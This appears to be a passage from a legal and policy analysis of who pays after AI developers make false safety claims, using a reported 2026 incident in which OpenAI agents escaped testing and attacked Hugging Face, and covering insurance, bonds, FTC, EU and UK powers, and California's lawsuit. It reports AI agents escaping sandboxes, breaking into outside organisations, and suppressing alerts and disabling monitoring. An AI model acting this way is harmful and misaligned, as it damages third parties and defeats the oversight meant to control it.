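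A victim might do better by arguing wilful blindness, a rule that treats people as knowing what they deliberately avoided finding out. Carelessly missing a warning through confusion doesn't qualify. In Alston & Bird's view, ignored warnings, disabled safeguards and excessive permissions could all affect the result. At OpenAI, where a team saw signs of agents reaching the internet in late May, much would depend on who knew and whether anyone chose not to investigate.

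Intent is easier to prove once the victim has complained. Amazon won a preliminary injunction against the AI company Perplexity over a browser agent that shopped in customers' Amazon accounts, largely because Amazon had expressly withdrawn permission. As of July, the injunction was on hold during an appeal, according to Alston & Bird. Perplexity meant its agent to visit Amazon, so the case is only partly comparable to an escape. By August 2026, according to Cohen and colleagues, no court had decided how to judge intent when an AI system, rather than a person, causes a break-in. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* explains that British law may have a similar gap for companies that carelessly release a harmful system.

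Even a good claim may not be worth pursuing. Hugging Face's chief executive told CNN that his company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the desire for long lawsuits against the largest AI developers, according to *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), a Russian-language report of the interview. Jacobs reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that he also asked OpenAI for complete traces of its agents' actions. Those traces would be important evidence in a lawsuit, but Hugging Face has no obvious way to compel OpenAI to hand them over unless it sues.

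Other victims may not know they have a claim. When Anthropic found that its models had broken into three organisations, two of them had not noticed. A lawsuit by someone else may not repay the victim. *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026) reports that a public interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI over the attack in September, but the nonprofit did not pay Hugging Face's response costs.

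The California Attorney General's complaint also argues that governments, businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. But a company that buys better defences and never suffers a break-in would find it very hard to recover that money under any of these laws.

### Bonds for the first emergency

Even a plaintiff who wins in court may recover little if the developer goes bankrupt. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, warns that a large catastrophe or a collapse in investor confidence could make AI companies insolvent, leaving victims or taxpayers to pay. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in selling AI insurance, but the warning is sound. Lenders with security over a bankrupt company's assets generally get paid first, and ordinary creditors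 share what is left. If $2 billion is left to cover $8 billion of ordinary claims, a victim that spent $40 million on containment gets back $10 million.

Mining regulators reduce this risk by requiring security first, and a 1977 federal law makes American coal companies post a bond before they start digging. The bond must be large enough for the regulator to restore the land if the company doesn't, and the regulator releases it in stages as the company does the work. The company usually gets the bond from a surety, a firm that promises to pay if the company doesn't and can then claim the money back from the company. An ordinary insurer bears the loss itself, so a bond leaves the company with more reason to prevent the damage.

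Some regulators let large coal companies "self-bond", which meant accepting the company's own promise to pay. Several of those companies, including Peabody Energy, then went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. An AI developer's high valuation could similarly look like good security, but the accident it has to pay for might also destroy that valuation.

An engineer can estimate the cost of restoring a mine from the size of the pit. Nobody can estimate the cost of the worst possible AI escape, but the cost of the first few weeks of a response is easier to estimate. A $100 million bond could pay for a search like the one OpenAI made through its logs, even at the upper estimate of $50 million, as well as specialist staff and some urgent repairs. At a hypothetical rate of 2% a year, a surety would charge the developer $2 million a year for the bond.

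AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds to cover major losses. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would hold it in safe assets while the developer paid them a regular fee. If a defined AI catastrophe occurred, the money would cover the losses. Otherwise the investors would get it back when the bond expired. Regulators could make these bonds a condition of a licence. The money would be safe if the developer went bankrupt, but the event that triggers payment would be hard to define. It could take years to prove that an AI agent had caused $1 billion of damage, while a more easily measured event, such as a long cloud outage, might have nothing to do with AI.

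### Layers of nuclear insurance

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 divides the cost of an American nuclear accident into layers. The reactor operator's private insurance pays first. If the damage exceeds that coverage, the operators of all large commercial reactors in the country owe an additional payment, up to a fixed maximum for each reactor. The act limits the industry's total liability, and Congress would have to decide how to handle any loss above the limit. Operators pay for the second layer only after an accident, so it ties up little money beforehand.

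According to Trout, nuclear insurers have contributed to safety through inspections, ratings and risk modelling. By the 1970s, despite having very little data, they estimated about one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation, while the latest government report estimated one in every 20,000. The insurers' estimate turned out to be the right order of magnitude.

Suppose AI developers had a similar system and one of them caused a $4 billion disaster. If its insurance covered $500 million, and each of five developers owed up to another $500 million, the two layers would supply $3 billion. The responsible developer's remaining assets, or taxpayers, would have to cover the last $1 billion.

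The United States has more than 90 reactors but only about half a dozen leading AI developers, so each developer would have to promise much more to raise the same total. The developers might also all run short of money at once, because a disaster that frightened investors away from one would probably frighten them away from its rivals just when those rivals had to pay. A statute could require developers to back the second layer with some form of financial security, although the layer would then lose much of its cost advantage.

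Developers could instead form a mutual, a nonprofit insurer that its policyholders own. Oxford Law Blogs notes that many of the largest US law firms have done this even though they compete and could buy commercial insurance. Trout also favours a mutual, because its members have reason to watch one another and none of them controls the board. He expects large AI companies would otherwise use captives, subsidiaries that insure their parent companies. Google and Microsoft already have captives. A captive would be a poor check on safety claims because the developer would be checking itself.

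### Compulsory liability insurance

Gabriel Weil, a law professor and non-resident fellow at LawAI, has proposed mandatory insurance for AI developers in a plan that LawAI republished in 2026. The government would set a minimum amount of cover and ensure that insurers could afford to pay claims. Insurers would assess each developer, perhaps with outside evaluators, and could make cover conditional on safety improvements. Each policy would cover the whole company, usually for a year, with a new assessment before a major change such as a frontier training run. Developers would remain legally liable for the harm they caused, and those whose systems were hard to assess would pay more for cover.

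Weil doesn't expect premiums to reflect the risk of the worst disasters, because an insurer facing a loss far beyond its capital has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and rely on public oversight and shared payments for losses private insurance can't cover.

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers can tell safe developers from dangerous ones. Cyber insurers have mostly relied on questionnaires that miss important technical details, and have based most premiums on the client's revenue or industry. Clients with better security often saved little. When ransomware claims rose sharply in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled the premiums of many clients. The lawyers insurers supply after an attack sometimes discourage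 written findings, in case a plaintiff uses them, and this practice could help an AI developer hide a false safety claim.

Trout replies that even crude premiums discourage risky activity if they are high enough overall, and that cyber insurers now scan their clients' systems continuously. This reasonably addresses how much risk the industry takes, but crude premiums do little about false safety claims. Trout (2024) proposed a compulsory government scheme that would charge developers a fee for each training run, based on the computing used. A developer that lied about its sandbox would then pay the same fee as an honest one that used as much computing.

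An insurer could charge a dishonest developer more only if it found out that the developer had lied. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that insurers cannot tell whether their clients' claimed controls exist. Clients also resist sharing internal data because the insurer might use it to dispute an insurance claim, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*. A legally required independent audit would give insurers better evidence than another questionnaire.

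### What insurers cover in 2026

Several kinds of insurance might cover part of the cost of an escape. The table draws on *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Stewarts.

| Policy | What it might pay for | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's cyber insurance | Investigation, data recovery and lost business | The policy's limits and its definition of an attack |
| Developer's cyber insurance | Claims arising from a "system failure" | The harm took place in someone else's systems |
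| Developer's errors and omissions insurance | Claims that it did its work badly | The claimant has to allege a wrongful act |
| Developer's general liability insurance | Some claims by outsiders | New exclusions for AI |
| Directors' and officers' insurance | Claims that managers misled shareholders | Exclusions for misconduct, and sometimes for AI |

The victim's cyber insurance looks the most useful. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* found in August that most cyber insurers were clarifying how their policies applied to AI rather than excluding it. QBE, for example, says its cyber policies still cover an ordinary cyber incident that starts with AI. But Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) reports that a policy with a headline limit of $5 million might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim.

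An insurer that pays the victim can usually take over the victim's right to sue the developer. A large insurer can afford a lawsuit that a company of 200 people can't, so the victim's own policy may be the most practical route to cost recovery. The insurer would still have to prove negligence or meet the CFAA's intent requirement.

General liability insurance is moving toward excluding AI claims. In January 2026, the body that drafts standard American policies released new forms that let insurers exclude generative AI. One form, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury arising from generative AI, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from corporate policies, though AIG told one regulator that it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions,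 according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*.

Insurers worry most about many claims arriving together. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but would struggle if a fault in a widely used model led to thousands of claims at once. That worry also makes it hard for developers to find large policies, and Trout reports that OpenAI and Anthropic could not buy enough cover.

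The exclusions were still spreading in November 2026, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). A specialist quoted in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) says insurers are removing AI cover from policies faster than they are adding it, though she runs a company that aims to help them price it. The chief executive of Marsh, another large broker, has warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

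### When the developer lied

Liability insurance normally covers carelessness but not fraud. If managers sincerely but carelessly claimed that a sandbox was secure, the insurer might pay. If they knew it was insecure, the insurer could cite an exclusion for dishonest or intentional acts. California law also forbids insurance for wilful acts, and for penalties or restitution in unfair-competition cases brought by the state. California's case against OpenAI relies partly on the state's unfair-competition law.

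Stewarts suggests that policyholders argue that intent is a state of a human mind, so an agent's conduct is not intentional wrongdoing by the company. If an agent carries out a "deliberate" attack of its own, the developer could use the same argument to defend itself under the CFAA and to keep its insurance.

The more convincingly a victim proves that the developer's managers lied, the more easily the insurer can refuse to pay. If the developer is short of money, the victim may do better to allege only carelessness, and the public might then never learn about the lie.

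The developer may also have given its insurer the same false account it gave the public. An insurer can often rescind a policy (cancel it from the beginning) if the application contained an important misstatement, and in some states even an honest mistake can be enough. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a federal court to rescind an Illinois electronics firm's cyber policy after a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the firm had wrongly claimed to protect its servers with multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. The firm agreed to the rescission. An AI developer that wrongly told its insurer that a sandbox blocked all internet access could lose its cover in the same way.

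Compulsory motor insurance deals better with lies by the policyholder. In Britain, an insurer generally has to pay an injured third party even if the driver lied to get the policy, and can then claim the money from the driver. Superfund has a narrower rule for ships. Claimants can sue whoever guaranteed the shipowner's ability to pay, and the guarantor can't refuse to pay on the grounds that the owner misled it, though it can refuse if the owner's wilful misconduct caused the incident.

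A law on AI insurance should require the insurer to pay victims and public bodies, up to the compulsory minimum, even if the developer lied, and let the insurer then sue the developer. A bond can achieve much the same result, because a surety generally has to honour its promise to the regulator even if the company deceived the surety. Insurers and sureties would charge more for the risk of being deceived, and honest developers would pay part of the increase. But insurers would also have a much stronger reason to inspect a sandbox before covering it. Insurance should not cover any penalty for the lie itself, because the developer would then have less reason to fear the penalty.

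## What regulators can make a developer pay for

A regulator can demand money from a company only where a statute allows it, and a statute that allows one kind of demand does not necessarily allow others. Five powers are relevant to false safety claims: an agency may be able to fine a developer, order it to repay the people it misled, charge it fees, order it to buy an audit, or withhold a permission until it buys one. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading business practices, is the federal agency best placed to act on a false safety claim made to the American public. Of the five powers, it has only those to fine, order repayment and order an audit, and each is limited.

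The Independent Offices Appropriation Act lets federal agencies charge for services, but the Supreme Court read it narrowly in *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974). The Court held that a charge under the Act can reflect only the value to the company paying it. A charge for benefits to the general public is closer to a tax, and taxation is a matter for Congress. An audit of a developer that has misled people mostly benefits the public, so an agency would need a more specific statute to bill the developer for it. The FTC collects fees from companies that notify it of large mergers because Congress set those fees by law, but it can't bill a company for investigating the company's advertising.

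### How the FTC lost its main route to money

The FTC enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in most industries. It doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone, so a careless safety claim can break the law just as a lie can. For a first offence, though, the FTC usually orders the company to stop and doesn't fine it.

For many years the FTC got money by going directly to federal court. Section 13(b) of its governing act lets it ask a judge for a permanent injunction, which forbids future violations, and many judges thought this also let them order restitution and disgorgement. The Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) describes section 13(b) as the FTC's primary way of getting money for first-time violations. Scott Tucker, whose companies made payday loans, challenged an order to pay $1.27 billion, and in 2021 the Supreme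 Court unanimously ruled in his favor.

The ruling, summarised in Justia's *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), relied on the structure of the act. An injunction concerns future conduct, while restitution and disgorgement concern past conduct. Two years after passing section 13(b), Congress added section 19, which allows monetary relief under certain conditions. Congress would have had little reason to add it if the FTC could already get the same money without meeting those conditions. The court said it was up to Congress to address the objection that the remaining routes were too weak to protect consumers. Later that year, the House of Representatives passed a bill to restore the power, but the Senate did not pass it.

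The FTC can still bring a case before its own administrative judge, obtain a final order against the company and then sue for redress under section 19. To win that suit, it has to show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. If the company later violates the order, the FTC can seek a civil penalty. It can also go straight to court for redress when a company breaks one of the FTC's formal trade rules, such as the one on telemarketing. No such rule covers AI safety claims, and the FTC usually takes years to write one.

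Suppose a developer falsely tells customers that its sandbox blocks all internet access, and agents get out and attack another company. Section 19 allows damages as well as refunds, for injured companies as well as consumers. But the false claim did not cause the attacked company's losses, because the agents would have escaped whatever the developer had told its customers. The FTC would do better to argue that the careless testing was itself an unfair practice. The developer's customers have a more direct link to the false claim, although many of them may have lost nothing they could measure. Section 19 also rules out punitive damages, and refunds to customers provide no money for an auditor.

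### An order to be "reasonable"

The FTC's data-security orders have often required companies to hire outside assessors, which is close to what an AI audit would need. Most companies accept these terms in settlements, but LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory in Georgia, fought them. An employee had installed a file-sharing program that exposed the personal details of about 9,300 patients, and in 2016 the FTC ordered LabMD to adopt a "reasonable" security programme and have an independent professional assess it every two years.

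The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the order in 2018. According to Justia's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the judges assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's carelessness was an unfair practice, but objected that the order didn't tell the company to stop doing anything in particular. Washington Legal Foundation (2018), a pro-business legal group, explains that the FTC would need clear and convincing evidence that LabMD had violated the order, and that "reasonable" was too vague for the agency ever to prove a violation. The outside assessor would have had to apply the same vague standard. Debevoise's *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018) noted that most of the FTC's existing data-security orders contained similar requirements, and suggested that the agency might have to base future orders on specific failings. The FTC has since written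 more detailed orders.

An order to "maintain reasonable containment" would probably fail in the same way. The FTC could instead order a developer to block outgoing connections from every test machine, record each attempt to make one, and give an outside assessor the complete logs within 30 days. A court could tell whether the developer had obeyed. But precise orders go out of date, and the next model might escape by a route the order doesn't list. The FTC could address this by requiring the assessor to look for new routes and report them, since even an open-ended search can have a definite budget, deadline and list of records.

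The Eleventh Circuit's ruling binds federal trial courts in only three states. But a company can appeal an FTC order in any circuit where it does business, so a developer with customers nationwide could choose the Eleventh.

### What AI companies have had to do

The FTC's case against Workado resembles a dispute over an AI developer's test results. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. Independent testing found it 53% accurate on general-purpose text, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025). The FTC alleged that Workado had trained or adjusted the underlying model to work well only on academic writing.

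| Company | What the FTC objected to | Main terms of the order | Payment | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workado | Claims about its detector's accuracy | Have evidence for such claims and keep it; email customers; file four annual reports | None | None listed |
| Air AI (proposed order) | Claims about earnings, refunds and performance | Stop selling business opportunities; make no false claims | $50,000 of an $18 million judgment | None listed |
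| Rytr (order later withdrawn) | A tool that could write fake customer reviews | Stop offering a review-writing service | None | None listed |

Workado must now have "competent and reliable" evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work. This rule is useful for safety claims too, because a developer would need its test results before publishing a claim. But Workado can collect the evidence and write the compliance reports itself. If it breaks the order, it faces a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, at the 2025 rate.

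The FTC could seek money from Air AI because it alleged violations of its telemarketing and business-opportunity rules as well as ordinary deception. The judgment was for $18 million, but the FTC said Air AI and its owners could not afford the full amount, so they would pay $50,000, or less than 0.3% of it, for consumer relief. A company can also agree to pay in a settlement, even where the FTC would have had difficulty getting the money in court. AccessiBe, which sold AI tools for making websites accessible to disabled people, agreed to pay $1 million, according to Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

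In December 2025, about a year after issuing the Rytr order, the FTC reopened the case on its own initiative and withdrew the order, something Skadden believes it had done only once or twice in the previous two decades. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) explains that the agency no longer thought its complaint described a violation of the law, and considered the order an undue burden on innovation. President Trump's AI Action Plan had called for a review of past FTC orders for such burdens. An audit that depends on an FTC order could likewise stop after a change of administration, whereas only Congress can repeal an audit duty in a federal statute.

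DiResta and Skadden expect the FTC to keep pursuing companies that lie about what their AI products can do. In a recent case that DiResta describes, a media company agreed to pay $880,000 over an "AI-powered" advertising service that supposedly listened to people's conversations. The FTC said the company was actually reselling email lists. Deception is harder to prove for a claim about containment, because the FTC has to show that the claim was likely to affect customers' decisions, and a developer could argue that nobody chooses a chatbot for the quality of its sandbox. That argument is weaker when the customer is a bank or hospital that gives the developer's agents access to its systems.

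### The investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. The agency had opened the investigation in the summer (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). By then, developers had disclosed several cases of agents exceeding their instructions and hacking outside websites (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026).

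In mid-October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas. According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the agency requested documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing and privacy materials. If the companies comply, the FTC can compare what they told customers with what their staff knew. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand runs to 50 pages, and that on 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. People at other AI companies received similar demands, but the FTC did not say who they were.

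Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (4 November 2026) reports that the FTC had announced no action against either company in its investigation and no date for the testimony. But the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had told Reuters that companies should answer for harm caused by their chatbots, and that reviews of the logs showed the systems following instructions rather than acting on their own. If the FTC made that argument in a case, a developer would find it harder to blame the harm on an agent acting on its own.

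For now, the companies pay their own lawyers and the staff who search for documents, and taxpayers pay the FTC's investigators. Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that the FTC's investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models. According to Infobae, the investigation also covers METR, an evaluator that takes no fee from developers. METR may now have legal bills because it examined them.

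If the FTC finds that a developer made a false claim, the Workado order suggests that the developer would probably settle by promising not to repeat the claim and to keep evidence for future ones. The agency could also press for an outside assessor, but it would have to negotiate for one or write an order that could survive an appeal like LabMD's.

### Fines and juries

Some federal agencies have imposed fines through their own tribunals, without first winning a lawsuit. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court restricted this practice. The SEC had found George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, liable for securities fraud and fined him $300,000 without a jury.

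The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains the reasoning. The US Constitution's Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in the kinds of case that English courts of law traditionally heard. The SEC needed a jury because a civil penalty punishes, which was the role of those courts, and because securities fraud closely resembles the old legal claim of fraud. A federal fine for lying about an AI system's safety would have much the same features, so an AI agency could not simply impose and collect one.

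The Supreme Court's next ruling on the subject, *FCC v. AT&T*, shows one way to draft a law that avoids the problem. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had issued penalties totalling about $196 million against four mobile carriers over their handling of customers' location data. In June 2026 the court upheld the FCC's procedure by eight votes to one, because nobody has to pay such a penalty unless the Justice Department sues and wins, and in that suit the carrier can have a jury decide the facts afresh. Until then the carrier owes no interest, and the FCC can't use the unpaid penalty against it in other matters.

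Congress could give an AI regulator the same procedure. The regulator would investigate and publish a proposed penalty, and the developer could pay it or wait to see whether the Justice Department sued. The Justice Department might lack the staff or political will to sue. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could instead let the agency bring its own lawsuits. The FTC already has to go to court for civil penalties, so *Jarkesy* changes little for it.

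Neither ruling settles whether an agency can charge a developer for an audit without a jury trial. The court has treated revenue collection as something an agency can decide without a jury, which supports the case for an industry-wide levy. A charge that only reimburses the regulator is also less like a punishment. But if a developer has to pay because an official decided that it lied, its lawyers will argue that the dispute is about fraud. A law that makes every developer pay for a required audit, whether or not it has done anything wrong, would avoid most of that argument.

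The Seventh Amendment doesn't apply in state courts, although most states have jury rights of their own.

### Where the fines go

Even a large fine may leave the auditor unpaid. Under the Miscellaneous Receipts Act, federal officials who receive money for the government must deposit it in the Treasury without deducting their costs. Congress then decides how to spend it, which stops an agency from financing itself through the fines it imposes.

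In 1990 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wanted to reduce a company's fine if the company paid for nuclear safety research. The federal government's auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office, decided that the commission had no authority to do so, because it would in effect have been spending money that Congress had not given it. An AI agency that let a developer fund safety research in place of a fine would meet the same objection.

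Congress can make exceptions to the Treasury rule, as it did when it created a fund at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau that uses civil penalties to compensate victims. It could create a similar fund for AI audits, but fines would be an unreliable source of income because they arrive years after the work and depend on the government winning. An agency can also avoid the rule if a statute lets it order the developer to hire an auditor directly. The government then never receives the money, and the auditor can start before anyone has decided on a fine.

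### California's $1 million ceiling

California's SB 53 deals with false safety claims more directly than the FTC's general law does. It forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. It also forbids large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their published safety frameworks. The penalty section, which Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026) reproduces, sets a maximum penalty for large developers of $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state Attorney General can sue for it, so Midas or a company in Hugging Face's position can complain to him but can't sue under that section.

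The ban covers only some false statements about safety. In AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the definition of catastrophic risk requires a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A false claim that a sandbox is secure could fall under the ban if the models inside could plausibly do that much harm. If they could do only $20 million of damage, the ban probably doesn't cover the claim unless it also misstates whether the company is following its framework.

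Before passing the bill, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, according to a California Assembly analysis. The exemption protects an honest forecast that proves wrong, but probably not a sincere assurance about a sandbox the developer never tested.

An earlier version of SB 53 would also have required outside audits. According to the California Assembly, the requirement would have started in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The final act requires no outside audits, so a developer that breaks it can owe the state money without the public getting an independent account of what happened.

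As Forlini reported, Midas alleges at least three violations by OpenAI. If a court found exactly three, it could impose at most $3 million, less than half the likely cost of the computing OpenAI used to search its logs after the Hugging Face attack. The state has so far relied on other laws in its response to that attack. The title page of the California Attorney General's complaint cites the unfair-competition and nuisance statutes, which allow a wider range of court orders. He requests a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, according to IBTimes UK, so a defendant would owe $1 million for 400 violations.

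### Europe's evaluations

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers over the developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission can demand documents. If those don't show whether a developer is complying, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also order an evaluation to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel. The developer has to provide access to the model, which can include the source code.

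Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with revenue of $40 billion, 3% is $1.2 billion, or 1,200 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53. The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently refuses it access or gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The rules on misleading information cover a developer's answers to the regulator's requests. Penalizing a false statement on the company's blog would require another legal basis, such as a breach of the developer's other duties under the act or of consumer law.

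The act's evaluation powers don't let the European Commission charge the developer for the experts, so the Commission would normally have to pay them from its own budget. The developer pays only for its side of the work, such as the engineers who set up access. Choosing the experts gives the Commission a degree of independence that no privately arranged audit has, but the expense of a difficult evaluation could discourage it from starting one. A large fine would not fix this, because fines go to the EU's general budget.

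A settlement could shift the cost to the developer. If the European Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The developer may offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. It could offer to pay for an outside audit, and would have good reason to if it might otherwise lose access to the European market.

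The EU's Digital Services Act makes the largest online platforms pay for an independent audit every year, in addition to a supervisory fee. But the platforms hire the auditors themselves, which creates the same conflict of interest as in audits paid for by developers.

### Reviews at the firm's expense

In Britain, section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) require a financial firm to pay for a review by an expert, known as a skilled person. The firm can hire an accountant, lawyer or technology specialist whom the FCA approves, or the FCA can appoint one itself. The FCA doesn't have to prove that the firm broke a rule, and the firm's suppliers have to give the expert reasonable help.

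In a similar review of an AI developer, the regulator would decide which logs and staff the expert needed access to. The developer would pay even if its safety claim proved true, which is the main unfairness of the system. Banks accept this as a cost of being allowed to operate, but an AI law could refund such developers from an industry fund.

The power doesn't guarantee that the public will see the results. In 2014 the FCA commissioned a skilled-person review of how the bank RBS had treated struggling small businesses. It later published a summary but declined to publish the full report, even after parts leaked. A parliamentary committee released the full report in February 2018. An AI law would need its own rule on publication, with limited redactions for security and trade secrets.

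Parliament has extended the idea to online services. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator, Ofcom, can appoint a skilled person or tell a service to appoint one, and the service pays that person directly. The act covers some AI chatbots, but it is mainly about illegal content and harm to children, so it would be a poor tool for investigating an agent that escaped during a private test.

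Under its fee for intervention scheme, the Health and Safety Executive uses its own staff and charges the firm for their time. Regulations give it the power to do this, and the hourly rate was £124 when the scheme began in 2012. At that rate, ten inspectors working 1,600 hours each would cost a developer about £2 million. AI specialists would cost more, and the rate would have to cover computing. But an hourly charge is easy to check, and the firm can reduce it by cooperating. The scheme's weakness for safety claims is that someone else has to pay for the inspection if the inspector finds no material breach or can't get enough evidence to decide.

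### No review, no approval

The FDA can make a drug company pay for an outside review without billing it. In the late 1980s, investigators found that some generic drug makers had bribed FDA officials and submitted false data. In 1991 the agency adopted a policy, now known as the Application Integrity Policy, for applicants that commit fraud, pay bribes or make untrue statements of material fact. If their conduct casts doubt on their data, the FDA can stop its scientific review of their pending applications until it is satisfied that the data are reliable.

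Before it restarts its review, the FDA expects the applicant to identify everyone involved in the wrongdoing, remove them from positions where they could affect the data, and look for other false statements. The policy calls for outside consultants to take part in this internal review, and the applicant hires and pays them. The applicant then gives the FDA a plan for correcting the problems. The FDA does its own inspections before it trusts the data again. The applicant pays without a court order because it would lose far more if its drugs remained unapproved.

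The FDA applied the policy to the Indian drug maker Ranbaxy in February 2009, after concluding that one of its plants had falsified data. The agency stopped reviewing applications that relied on the plant's data. More than four years later, in 2013, Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to federal charges, and the company agreed to pay $500 million to settle criminal and civil cases.

Applied to AI, the FDA's policy would rightly require a developer that had made a false claim to pay to restore confidence in its other claims before it could release another model. But the FDA has this leverage because companies need its approval to sell new drugs, and AI developers don't need any US federal agency's approval to release a new model. The FDA's policy also responds to false statements made to the agency. A similar AI policy should cover public statements too, or a developer could give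 the regulator accurate test results while making different claims in its advertising.

New York comes closest to having such leverage, because a large developer can't operate a frontier model there without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the state's costs. The RAISE Act doesn't require the state to reject a filing from a developer that made a false safety claim. An amendment could require such a developer to pay for an independent review by an expert the state chooses before the state accepts its next filing. The state would also need a deadline for deciding whether to accept the review, so that an official couldn't keep a model off the market by delaying.

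## What courts can order a developer to pay for

A judge can choose from more remedies than a regulator and fit an order to the case, but has to wait until somebody sues and, for most remedies, proves their claim. California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, is the most direct attempt so far to use these remedies against a developer over its claims about containment and monitoring.

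### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint is 31 pages long, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). It names the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, the for-profit OpenAI Group PBC, and 100 "Does", placeholders for defendants the state may identify later.

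The first claim relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove a practice fraudulent, the state has to show that a statement was likely to deceive people, but not that OpenAI meant to deceive them or that anyone relied on the statement.

The California Attorney General disputes OpenAI's claims that it kept strict control of its models, used secure sandboxes, monitored the models robustly, and applied appropriate safeguards throughout development. He alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models during training and testing, broke its own internal policies, and continued despite evidence that its containment was too weak.

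Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it has disclosed publicly. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The October disclosure helps show that the monitoring was weak, but it doesn't settle whether an assurance from last spring was misleading at the time. OpenAI could also argue that words such as "strict" are too vague to deceive anyone.

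The second claim is public nuisance, an old legal action against conduct that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or comfort of a whole community. Examples include a factory that pollutes a river and a building that could collapse into the street. California argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing endangers everyone who depends on connected computers, and that this danger outweighs the testing's social value.

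OpenAI has replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has made an extensive and transparent effort to understand it, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If other developers had the same problem, that could help OpenAI argue that its testing was no more careless than the industry norm. It is a weaker answer to the claim about misleading statements, because a developer can falsely describe even an ordinary sandbox.

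About a week after the lawsuit was filed, The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported on the allegations, which Bonta had described in his weekly newsletter. No judge had ruled on them by then.

### What California has asked for

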